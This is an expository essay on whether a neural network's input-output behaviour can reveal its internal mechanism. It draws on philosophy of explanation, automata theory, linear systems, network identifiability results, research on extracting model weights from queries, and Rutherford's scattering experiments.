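# Can knowing a neural network's input-output behaviour amount to understanding its mechanism?

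## What is the difference between knowing what a network does and knowing how it does it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer calculates through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its inputs are numbers that represent the words of a question or the pixels of a photograph, and its outputs are numbers that represent a next word or a label. Engineers choose the network's general layout and fill it with random numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, then adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. For a language model, this takes trillions of guesses at the next word. The engineers can fully describe how they made the network, but they mostly can't describe how it works.

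We can study a trained neural network either by giving it inputs and recording the outputs, or by examining what happens inside it in between. Recording outputs is much easier and works on any system we can query, so it matters whether it could ever give us the understanding that looking inside is meant to provide. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the same question about minds long before large neural networks existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

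### A network small enough to write down

A network is made of units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called the connection's weight, and adds up the products. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to the total before passing it on. A common one, ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. The number a unit passes on for a particular input is its activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights are fixed once training ends.

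Take two networks that each add three non-negative numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Both have a middle layer of two units and a single output unit, with eight weights in all. In the left-first adder, one middle unit computes *a* + *b*, the other passes *c* along, and the output unit adds the two, so the network works out (*a* + *b*) + *c*. In the right-first adder, one middle unit passes *a* along and the other computes *b* + *c*, which gives *a* + (*b* + *c*). With the weights written as matrices, output layer first, the two networks are

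$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both products come to the same thing: one times each input, added together. (ReLU never changes anything, because no total is ever negative.)

| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Left-first: middle layer | Right-first: middle layer | Output of both |
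|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 2, 7 | 9 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 5, 4 | 1, 8 | 9 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 | 15 |

The middle layers agree only when *b* is zero, but the outputs always agree. This follows from algebra, so more testing cannot reveal a difference in the outputs.

Large language models contain the same kind of arithmetic in enormous quantity. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design in which a running list of numbers passes through many layers and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

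$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* is the running list and *h′* is the list after the attention term has joined it. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP term is a small network of the adders' own type, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, in which σ is the bend and b₁ and b₂ are added constants. With the constants at zero, ReLU for σ and the matrices above for W₁ and W₂, this formula is one of the adders.

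Researchers who have a copy of a network can read and change every weight and activation. For instance, they can record some activations on one prompt and paste them into the network's processing of another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Reading the weights is about as good as understanding them when there are only eight, but someone with a complete list of billions can still be unable to say what the network will do with a new prompt, let alone why.

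### Function, algorithm and implementation

A person with complete access to a machine that processes information can still fail to understand it, because there is more than one thing to know about it. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels of description.

The top level is what the register computes and why. It computes addition because addition matches what shoppers find fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, and an item returned for a refund should cancel out. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately should not change the total. Marr points out that together these rules single out addition as the right operation. The rule about piles is the associative law, and it is why the two adders give the same total even though they group the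 goods differently.

The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents numbers. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. Several algorithms can usually do the same job, and they may differ in speed or in how well they handle errors. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm that the register carries out with transistors. Marr also mentions a working noughts-and-crosses machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

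For neural networks, the bottom level includes numerical details as well as physical ones. Suppose someone doubles the weights leading into the left-first adder's *a* + *b* unit and halves the weight leading out. On the input 2, 3, 4, that unit's activation is now 10 instead of 5, but the output is still 9. The network still adds *a* and *b* first, so it runs the same algorithm with different numbers. Different weights therefore don't always mean that a network does its task differently, and an account of how it does the task has to specify which internal differences count.

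Marr thought complete understanding required all three levels, but he gave the top one priority over the two that describe internal workings. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. His top level is more than a table of inputs and outputs, because it also includes the reasons the mapping suits the task.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same steps. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1973), in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*, associate this distinction with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was interested in what a psychological theory has to get right. In *Explanations in Psychology*, Fodor observed that indistinguishable movements may come from quite different processes in the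 body. Conversely, a rat that presses a bar with its left paw and then with its right has, for the psychologist's purposes, done the same thing twice. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, applied the terms to theories of people. A theory that reproduces only a person's responses is weakly equivalent to that person. Someone who proposes a theory that also gives the procedure behind the responses is claiming strong equivalence.

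"By the same steps" is loose, and this matters for cases like the rescaled adder. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, by the philosopher David Buller, gives a stricter test. Two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between their counterparts. The rescaled adder and the original pass this test because every first activation can be matched with its double. The left-first and right-first adders fail. On the input 2, 3, 4, the left-first middle layer is (5, 4) and the right-first one is (2, 7), so those states would have to be counterparts. But on 1, 4, 4, the left-first layer is (5, 4) again while the right-first layer is (1, 8), so (5, 4) would need two counterparts, and the test allows only one.

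### What counts as a mechanism

Outside computing, scientists who ask how something works are usually asking for a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition, which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* puts this definition first among the three that philosophers cite most often. When nerve cells signal to each other, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. The mechanism also includes where the entities are and the order in which the activities happen.

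Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A→B→C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can name the activity, the explanation has a gap there. They regard a description purely in terms of inputs, outputs and changes of state as impoverished, because it leaves out what produces those outputs and changes. In the left-first adder, the entities are the units, the activities are weighting and summing, and the organisation is which units feed into which. A table of sums gives A and C but omits B and both arrows.

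They had molecular biology and neurobiology in mind and left open how widely the definition applies beyond those fields. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks, and Barez and colleagues similarly use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and of the operations on them that together produce a behaviour. The survey defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model $f_\theta: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, where θ stands for the weights and constants, through pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ with the inputs *x* drawn from a finite test set. This approach treats the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability studies the same function by examining how its internal computations, meaning the activations and the parameters θ that produce them, relate to behaviour. Elsewhere, the survey counts work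 as mechanistic only if it makes causal claims and supports them by intervening inside the network, so reading off activations is not enough.

These definitions classify research by what the researcher examines, not by what the researcher can learn, so someone who examines only input-output pairs might still infer something about the network's internals. Williams and colleagues go further and call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, since patterns of breakdown and odd results in edge cases have always helped scientists work out mechanisms. They accept that success on a task does not establish how a model achieves it, but they do not think this justifies ignoring behaviour.

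### Three questions in one

Asking whether knowledge of behaviour can amount to understanding of mechanism runs together three questions, and the two adders pull them apart.

Behaviour does not determine the mechanism here, because the complete record of sums fits both adders. Buller generalises the point, arguing that if any algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do. For example, one could add 7 at some step and subtract it later. This difficulty is different from having too few tests. Buller discusses a computer, imagined by the philosopher Owen Flanagan, that returns each number from 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 when given 6. Its rule is (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4)(*n*−5) + *n*. Somebody who stopped at five tests would have the wrong function, and a sixth test would correct them. Another test would not help with the adders, because their whole function is already known and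 only the mechanism is uncertain.

Behaviour can be good evidence about a mechanism even when it does not determine the mechanism. Suppose a workshop makes adders and multipliers, and 99 of every 100 adders it makes are left-first, meaning that they add *a* and *b* first. If a few trials show that a device from this workshop adds, its owner can be 99 per cent confident that it is left-first, although a right-first adder would have passed the same trials. The outputs rule out the multipliers, but the owner's confidence about the order of addition comes from knowing what the workshop makes. If it made the two kinds of adder in equal numbers, the same outputs would leave the owner with even odds.

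How much such evidence can show depends partly on what one counts as behaviour. Pylyshyn describes a mystery box that emits single and double electrical spikes, with the double spike coming first except after one special pattern. A computer model could reproduce this perfectly and reveal almost nothing about the box, because the box is sending English words in Morse code and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German words, the regularity would disappear, and an observer who saw this would know without opening the box that its wiring was not responsible. Pylyshyn thinks response times and errors can reveal still more about a process. Buller is more doubtful. He argues that timing can decide between rival algorithms only if an algorithm's steps correspond systematically to types of brain state, so researchers have to study the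 procedure and the brain together.

Timing doesn't distinguish the adders as defined, because both take two layers. Rounding would distinguish them. On a machine that keeps only two significant digits, the left-first adder given 100, 4 and 4 rounds 104 down to 100 twice and returns 100, while the right-first adder computes 8 first, gets 108 and returns 110. With exact arithmetic their outputs are the same, and the way to tell them apart is to change a value inside.

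Knowing a device's behaviour can be enough to infer its mechanism without amounting to an understanding of that mechanism. Suppose the workshop had only ever made left-first adders. Anyone who knew this could work out the mechanism from the device's behaviour. But someone who had only memorised every sum would not know that the device has a middle step, and could not say what would happen to the output if that step went wrong.

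Not everyone thinks an explanation has to get the middle step right. Flanagan imagined a programmer revealing that his computer ends each calculation by adding 2*n* − *n* rather than plain *n*, and he was inclined to accept both descriptions as genuine explanations of what it does. Buller objects that the two give incompatible accounts of the states the machine passes through, so at most one of them is true of it. Buller seems right about this, since "it adds *a* and *b* first" is false of an adder that starts with *b* and *c*, however well it predicts the total. Flanagan's view is easier to defend when we only want to explain the total, because addition gives the same total however the numbers are grouped, and describing either adder's middle layer would add nothing to that explanation. Philosophers disagree about what a model must do, beyond predicting correctly, before it explains anything.

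## How much of the inside can be deduced from input-output behaviour alone?

Take a sealed device with five on-off switches and one lamp. The switches have 2⁵ = 32 settings, so a complete record of the device's behaviour is a table with 32 rows. The lamp can be on or off in each row, which makes 2³² possible tables, about 4.3 billion. Each new test fills in one row and halves the number of tables that remain. For a device with *n* switches, *m* different tests leave

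$$2^{\,2^n-m}$$

candidates. With five switches and 20 tests, that is 2¹² = 4,096. In exactly half of these the lamp is on in any given untested row, so the 20 results alone give no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other at the next test.

Predicting the next result requires an assumption about the device. If we assume the lamp depends on at most two of the five switches, only 112 of the 4.3 billion tables remain possible, and 20 tests chosen at random will almost always leave just one. Real networks also require such assumptions because they have too many possible inputs to test. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values.

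Mathematicians often set this difficulty aside by assuming the whole mapping is known, and then ask what is still unknown about the inside. Konda (2026) states in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* that an internal property follows from the mapping only if every candidate with that mapping has the property. If the left-first and right-first adders are the only candidates, we can deduce from the sums that the system has two middle units, but not whether it adds *a* and *b* first. What can be deduced therefore depends heavily on which systems count as candidates, and much of the disagreement between the results for automata, circuits and neural networks comes from differences in that choice.

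### Machines with a few internal states

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, each symbol moves it to a next state, and its output depends on its current state. Here are two automata that read 0s and 1s and output whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

| Machine | State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
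|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | E | E | O | even |
| Two-state | O | O | E | odd |
| Four-state | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
| Four-state | 1 | 1 | 2 | odd |
| Four-state | 2 | 2 | 3 | even |
| Four-state | 3 | 3 | 0 | odd |

The four-state machine counts 1s modulo four but outputs only the parity of the count, so it gives the same outputs as the two-state machine on every input sequence. If a fault made state 2 output "odd", the four-state machine would be wrong after two, six or ten 1s but still right after four or eight. Changing the output of one state in the two-state machine could not produce this pattern of errors.

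In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a finite-state machine by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. The other machine could, for example, have extra states that it reaches only after more input symbols than the experimenter tried.

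*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) quotes another, more encouraging theorem of Moore's, about machines in which inputs can lead from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can tell apart from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, if we ignore the states' names.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, explains how input-output behaviour determines that smallest machine. Two input histories are equivalent if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. A history with one 1 is equivalent to a history with three, because adding the same symbols to both always leaves them with the same parity. Histories that are not equivalent must put the machine in different states, or it couldn't respond differently to the continuation that separates them. One state for each class of equivalent histories is enough, so the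 smallest machine has as many states as there are classes, which is two for parity.

This gives an outside observer some knowledge of the inside. States 0 and 2 of the four-state machine together correspond to E, and states 1 and 3 together correspond to O. In any automaton with this behaviour, the states that inputs can reach fall into groups that follow the two-state diagram. So the smallest machine is a correct but coarse description of every candidate. It includes all the distinctions that the behaviour requires and omits any others that the actual machine makes.

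### Learning a machine by asking questions

The mapping of an automaton covers infinitely many input sequences, so nobody can list it in full. Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* can still find the smallest machine with that mapping after finitely many questions, if a teacher answers them. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, describes two kinds of question the learner may ask. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence and asks for the machine's output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it's wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence on which it fails.

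The notes include a worked example of a machine that reads *a*s and *b*s and answers yes if the number of *b*s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This is the same four-state counter as before, except that it counts *b*s instead of 1s and answers yes only in state 3.

The learner first tests the empty sequence, *a* and *b*, gets three noes, and proposes a one-state machine that always answers no. The teacher replies with the counterexample *bbb*, which should get a yes. The learner then checks *bb* and gets a no. Since *bb* leads to a yes after an initial *b* but not from the start, the machine must be in different states before and after the first *b*. The learner next proposes a two-state machine that also always answers no, and the same counterexample, *bbb*, reveals a third state. Membership queries alone then show that the state after *bbb* matches none of the three, and the learner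 proposes the correct four-state machine.

For a smallest machine with *m* states, an alphabet of *k* symbols and counterexamples of length at most *n*, the notes give a limit of *m* equivalence queries and about *m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log *n* membership queries. For the counter, this is four equivalence queries and roughly 55 membership queries. These numbers are very small, but a sealed box answers only membership queries. Those alone can never identify the machine, because infinitely many machines agree with any finite set of answers.

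A limit on the number of states can replace the teacher. If two machines with at most *n* states each differ, they differ on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 symbols. For four states and two symbols, there are only 127 such sequences to try, but the number grows exponentially with *n*. Suppose a lock opens only for one particular sequence of 40 zeros and ones. Its smallest machine has just 42 states, yet a tester without help might need about 1.1 trillion attempts to open it. A teacher asked for a counterexample to "it never opens" would have to reveal the combination immediately. Much of what L\* achieves depends on this kind of help.

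If the learner questioned the four-state parity checker instead, L\* would return the two-state machine. The parity checker has the same wiring between states as the remainder counter, but the counter's output ("yes in state 3") lets the learner distinguish all four states, while the parity checker's output ("even or odd") merges them into two pairs.

### Linear systems

Control engineers ran into the same problem with systems that change continuously, such as electrical filters. A linear system with constant parts obeys

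$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Fx+Gu,\qquad y=Hx$$

where *u* is the list of inputs, *y* the list of outputs, and *x* the list of internal quantities, or state variables. *F*, *G* and *H* are fixed matrices. If the system starts at rest, its complete input-output behaviour follows from its response to a single sharp pulse, which is *He*^(*Ft*)*G* at time *t* after the pulse. Kalman calls any system that reproduces this response a realisation of it, and an irreducible (or minimal) realisation has as few state variables as possible.

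Now describe the inside with different variables, *x̄* = *Tx*, where *T* is any matrix that has an inverse. The new system has matrices

$$\bar F=TFT^{-1},\qquad \bar G=TG,\qquad \bar H=HT^{-1}$$

and its pulse response is *HT*⁻¹ · *Te*^(*Ft*)*T*⁻¹ · *TG*. Every *T* cancels against a *T*⁻¹, leaving *He*^(*Ft*)*G* as before. Kalman proved that, for constant systems, this is the only freedom left once the realisation is minimal.

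"Only a change of coordinates" makes this freedom sound harmless, like switching from metres to feet. But *T* can also mix the variables, and then it can change which part feeds which. Compare two devices with two state variables each:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{chain:}\quad &\dot x_1=-x_1+u, &&\dot x_2=-2x_2+x_1, &&y=x_2\\ \text{side by side:}\quad &\dot z_1=-z_1+u, &&\dot z_2=-2z_2+u, &&y=z_1-z_2\end{aligned}$$

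The dot means rate of change. In the chain, the input drives *x*₁, which drives *x*₂, which is the output. In the side-by-side device, the input drives both parts, neither affects the other, and the output is their difference. Setting *z*₁ = *x*₁ and *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ turns one set of equations into the other, so the devices respond identically to every input. But if someone held the first variable at zero, the chain would stop responding, while the side-by-side device would still respond through *z*₂. Their parts are organised differently, so these are different mechanisms. Both are minimal, so assuming maximum economy does not decide between them.

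Less can be deduced about systems that are not minimal. Kalman divides the inside of a linear system into four parts, according to whether the inputs can influence a part (controllability) and whether the part can influence the outputs (observability). The pulse response depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. For example, a well-behaved device might also contain a variable *w* that obeys *dw*/*dt* = *w* + *u* and feeds into nothing else. After one pulse, *w* grows exponentially, but its growth never affects the outputs. In a real machine, *w* might be a temperature or a voltage that eventually destroys something. *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for such hidden behaviour. They had treated the input-output description as complete, but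 it is complete only for a system that is fully controllable and observable.

### Circuits that match at their terminals

One of Kalman's examples is an electrical network with a coil in one branch and a capacitor in the other. If their values are correctly matched and the network starts at rest, it always draws the same current as a single resistor. The coil and the capacitor both stay active, but their effects on the current cancel.

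Equivalent circuits are an older and more familiar case. By Thévenin's theorem, any network of voltage sources and resistors behaves at a pair of terminals like one voltage source in series with one resistor. For example, two 2-ohm resistors in series across a 10-volt source form a voltage divider. With terminals at the two ends of one resistor, the divider gives 5 volts when nothing is attached, and its equivalent resistance is that of the two resistors in parallel, 1 ohm. A 5-volt source in series with a 1-ohm resistor therefore behaves the same at the terminals, whatever is connected to them.

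| Attached to the terminals | Voltage at the terminals, both circuits | Heat given off inside the divider | Heat given off inside the 5-volt circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 V | 25 W | 0 W |
| A 1-ohm resistor | 2.5 V | 31.25 W | 6.25 W |
| A plain wire | 0 V | 50 W | 25 W |

With nothing attached, 2.5 amps still flow through the divider's resistors at 10 volts, while no current flows in the 5-volt circuit. The divider gives off 25 watts more heat than the 5-volt circuit under every load, so a person could tell the two boxes apart by touch.

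Counting heat as an output rules out a candidate that voltage and current could not, but it doesn't determine what is in the box. Adding another 1-ohm resistor directly across the 5-volt source makes that circuit also give off an extra 25 watts under every load. It then matches the divider in voltage, current and heat, with a different source and a different arrangement of resistors. Response times and errors can narrow the candidates in the same way, and psychologists have long used reaction times for this. How far they narrow them depends on which candidates were plausible to begin with. For an image-classifying neural network, the corresponding choice of outputs is whether the observer sees the network's numerical scores or only the winning label.

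### When a network's function fixes its weights

Some of the strongest positive results are about neural networks, even though they have far more internal parts than these circuits do.

Héctor Sussmann proved an early result in 1992 for networks with a single output and one hidden layer between input and output. The hidden units apply tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, as does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates Sussmann's theorem and uses it to characterise all the weights that give the same function. If no smaller network computes the function, swaps and sign flips are the only changes to the weights that preserve it. A network with ten hidden units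 still has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings of the weights, but they all describe the same network with its hidden units reordered or their signs flipped.

Charles Fefferman extended this to many layers in 1994. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) states his result as follows: tanh networks that satisfy certain genericity conditions are unique up to the obvious symmetries. Genericity conditions exclude coincidences among the weights that would almost never occur if the weights were random. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes this as the first known identification result for networks with several layers, and adds that Fefferman's exact conditions came from what the proof needed. Fefferman thought it would be interesting to find the minimal conditions.

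These networks are easier to identify from their behaviour than Kalman's systems because each unit is nonlinear. In a linear system, one layer can mix the internal variables with any *T* and the next can undo it. Applying tanh to each unit separately rules out most choices of *T*, because the tanh of a mixture of two units' totals is generally not the same mixture of their activations. The next layer can still undo only swaps and sign flips. With ReLU, it can undo swaps and rescalings like that of the rescaled adder.

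This doesn't apply to the two adders because ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged, so both networks are linear on non-negative inputs. If the middle units apply ReLU and the inputs are −1, 2 and 0, the left-first adder computes *a* + *b* = 1 and returns 1. The right-first adder replaces −1 with zero, computes *b* + *c* = 2 and returns 2. Inputs outside the range the designer had in mind can therefore reveal the order of addition when non-negative inputs can't.

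In ReLU networks, the exceptions make up more than a negligible fraction of possible networks. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that one unit may be inactive whenever a unit feeding into it is active. A small change to the weight between them then has no effect on any output, so no number of queries can determine that weight. For networks whose units apply polynomials, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves uniqueness results for two layers, but the general case depends on an unproved conjecture.

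### Attention layers

The learned matrices in a transformer's attention layers can also change without affecting its output. An attention layer replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The weights come from scores *x*ᵀ*QK*ᵀ*x′* between pairs of vectors, where *Q* and *K* are learned matrices. Only the product *QK*ᵀ affects the scores, so replacing *Q* with *QG* and *K* with *K*(*G*⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible *G*. If *Q* has 64 columns, almost any choice of *G*'s 4,096 entries works. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists further symmetries for layers with several attention heads running in parallel, including reordering the heads.

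*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still listed as an open problem whether a deep attention network's function at least determines the products. In October Konda proved that it does for stacks of single-head attention layers, including those with softmax, the standard way of turning scores into averaging weights. For all but exceptional settings of the weights, the function determines every layer's scores, expressed in terms of the original input, and the combined effect of the matrices that transform the averaged vectors. The result doesn't yet cover an actual language model, because the stacks lack a transformer's MLP layers and each layer's output replaces its input instead of adding to it.

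Konda's exceptional cases resemble Kalman's unobservable parts. Suppose a three-layer stack reads two words, and the second layer's score matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The second layer then gives both words the same vector. The third layer averages these two identical vectors and gets the same vector back, whatever its scores are. Someone who knew the entire input-output function therefore couldn't tell whether the third layer's scores are all zero.

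Even where the theorem applies, deep layers can be nearly undetectable. When the input vectors differ only by a small amount ε, layer *i* first affects their average at order ε^(2·3^(*i*−1)). For ε = 0.1, the effects are about 10⁻² for the first layer, 10⁻⁶ for the second, 10⁻¹⁸ for the third and 10⁻⁵⁴ for the fourth, while standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Inputs that differ more should make the deeper layers easier to detect, but a proof that the function determines the scores doesn't guarantee that anyone could measure them.

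A weaker result applies to a network's final layer. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave identically and satisfy some standard conditions, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. This is Kalman's change of coordinates again. Behaviour can therefore determine what information the final layer holds, up to the choice of coordinates, without determining how the earlier layers produced it.

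### What people have recovered from queries

Uniqueness proofs assume perfect knowledge of the network's input-output function. Several groups have instead tried to recover weights from a finite number of queries, partly because companies want to know whether customers could copy a secret model.

Rolnick and Körding showed why a ReLU network's weights can be recovered from its input-output behaviour. The network's output is linear within each of many patches of input space, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, the inputs at which this happens form a flat sheet whose position and tilt reflect the unit's weights. The sheets of later units bend where they cross those of earlier units, by an amount that depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding proved that the sheets determine the number of units, their arrangement, and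 the hidden layers' weights up to reordering and rescaling, again with negligible exceptions. The proof assumes that the patches are all distinguishable and that the sheets of connected units cross.

In small experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, where a small fraction of the weights sometimes remained unknown. They estimated that the number of queries needed for the first layer would grow roughly as the number of inputs times the total number of units, times a logarithmic factor. For networks of constant width, that is only slightly more than the number of weights. They also noted that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

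Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov then adapted methods from codebreaking, treating the weights like a secret key. Their method, described in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), needed orders of magnitude fewer queries per weight than earlier work and produced much more accurate copies. The number of queries grew only polynomially with the size of the network, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the computing time to polynomial and demonstrated the method on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, which is still hundreds of times smaller than a language model with a billion.

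Those methods all rely on precise numerical outputs. Someone who sees only the winning label learns much less from each query. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered very small networks from labels alone. One network with 2,048 inputs, four hidden units and one output, a little over 8,000 parameters in total, took between 10 and 12 million queries to recover, more than a thousand for each parameter. The computation required grew roughly as *n*·2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*) for *n* units in *k* hidden layers, which makes the method infeasible for much larger networks.

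Later in 2024, Carlini and other colleagues proposed a label-only method whose queries and computing time both grow polynomially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. In networks trained on images of digits and clothing, some deep units stayed active on practically every random input, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switched one off could grow exponentially with the network's depth. A ReLU unit that never switches off is linear, so input-output behaviour doesn't reveal it, just as it doesn't reveal the order of addition in the adders. Missing these units also caused errors in later layers. The same paper offers an algorithm that handles them, so it disputes the claim of polynomial growth more than the possibility of recovery.

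By 2026 researchers had extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across all parts of an image. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this work. Researchers could already recover one common type, which averages neighbouring values, from labels alone, but the earlier methods for networks that take the maximum of those values needed the raw scores.

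### From the weights to an explanation

When a network is successfully recovered from its input-output behaviour, the results of experiments on the copy's internals also apply to the original, once the units are matched and rescaled. Input-output data can therefore sometimes reveal a network's mechanism.

However, the person must already know what kind of system is in the box. The uniqueness theorems only compare networks of the same type, so they don't rule out an ordinary computer program that calculates the same function by other steps, or a network with a different design. Someone who recovers a ReLU network from a company's answers has found the right weights if the company is running a ReLU network of that kind, but the answers alone can't establish that it is.

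Even with the right weights, the person is only in the same position as the engineers who trained the network, who generally can't explain it either. The 1.2 million recovered numbers determine which label the image classifier gives to any picture, but they don't directly show whether it recognises aeroplanes by their wings or by the blue sky behind them. To find out, the person has to study the network, just as the engineers would.

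Anyone who has the copy can find out what a particular change to its parts would do by making the change and running it. But the classifier has 2,048 hidden units, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ different sets of units to switch off, and a table of all the effects is as impossible to produce as a table of all the inputs. An explanation has to be much shorter than that. For the four-state parity checker, it is "count the 1s modulo four and report whether the count is odd". A reader can work this out at a glance from the four rows of the transition table. Nobody can do that with a million weights, and the theorems showing that the weights are unique don't supply the shorter description.

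## What has physics learned about hidden structure from the outside?

Recovering a neural network's weights from its outputs requires knowing beforehand what kind of network it is. Physicists in 1911 had no such specification for the atom and no instrument that could show its inside. They still worked out where its charge is concentrated by firing particles at it and counting how many came out in each direction.

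### Particles that bounced off gold

In J. J. Thomson's model, positive charge fills the atom evenly, and light, negative electrons sit inside it. Charge spread so widely can only slightly deflect a fast alpha particle, which is positive and thousands of times heavier than an electron. But when Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at gold foil 0.00004 cm thick, about 1 in 20,000 turned through an average of 90 degrees.

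Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, argued that many small deflections could not add up to such sharp turns. Geiger had also tested foil about four times as thick, which turned half the particles by more than roughly 2 degrees. If that spread came from many small random deflections, the share of particles turning by more than θ degrees would be about (1/2)^(θ²/4), so only about 1 in 10⁶¹⁰ would turn by more than 90 degrees. A particle that turned so sharply must have met an enormous force inside a single atom.

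Rutherford then calculated what would happen if one kind of charge sat at a point in the centre of the atom. An alpha particle heading straight for a positive centre slows down, stops at some distance *b* from it and goes back the way it came. A particle whose path would have missed the centre by a distance *p* swings round in a curve and leaves at an angle θ to its original direction, where cot(θ/2) = 2*p*/*b*. A miss of *b*/2 gives 90 degrees, while a miss of 10*b* gives less than 6. Since the particles hit the foil at random, the share that would pass within *p* of some centre is proportional to *p*². It follows that a small detector at distance *r* from the foil counts

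$$y=\frac{Q\,n\,t\,b^2}{16\,r^2\,\sin^4(\theta/2)}$$

particles per unit area, where *Q* is the number of particles fired, *n* the number of atoms per unit volume and *t* the thickness of the foil. A detector at 30 degrees should therefore count about 194 times as many particles as one at 150 degrees. Geiger's counts between those angles were in substantial agreement with the formula.

Rutherford also considered whether the central charge consisted of separate unit charges, far enough apart to deflect particles individually. A gold atom would then need at least 10,000 of them to produce the observed number of large deflections, instead of about 100 acting together. So much charge would have caused far more small deflections than Geiger had measured.

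Thomson's and Rutherford's theories made very different predictions only for deflections that few particles undergo, so those particles were needed to tell the theories apart. J. A. Crowther had measured how thick a metal sheet must be to turn half of a beam of electrons by more than a given angle, and his results seemed to confirm Thomson's theory. But Rutherford showed that his own theory gave the same relation between angle and thickness, apart from a constant factor.

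Even from the rare deflections, Rutherford could not tell whether the central charge was positive or negative, because an attractive centre turns a particle through the same angle as a repulsive one. He also could not tell how widely the charge was spread, only that the region had to be very small. For fast alpha particles and a central charge of 100 units, *b* was about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² cm, roughly three thousand times smaller than the atom's radius. Outside a ball of charge, the electric force is the same as if all the charge were at its centre, so particles that turn back before they reach the ball cannot reveal its size or what is in it.

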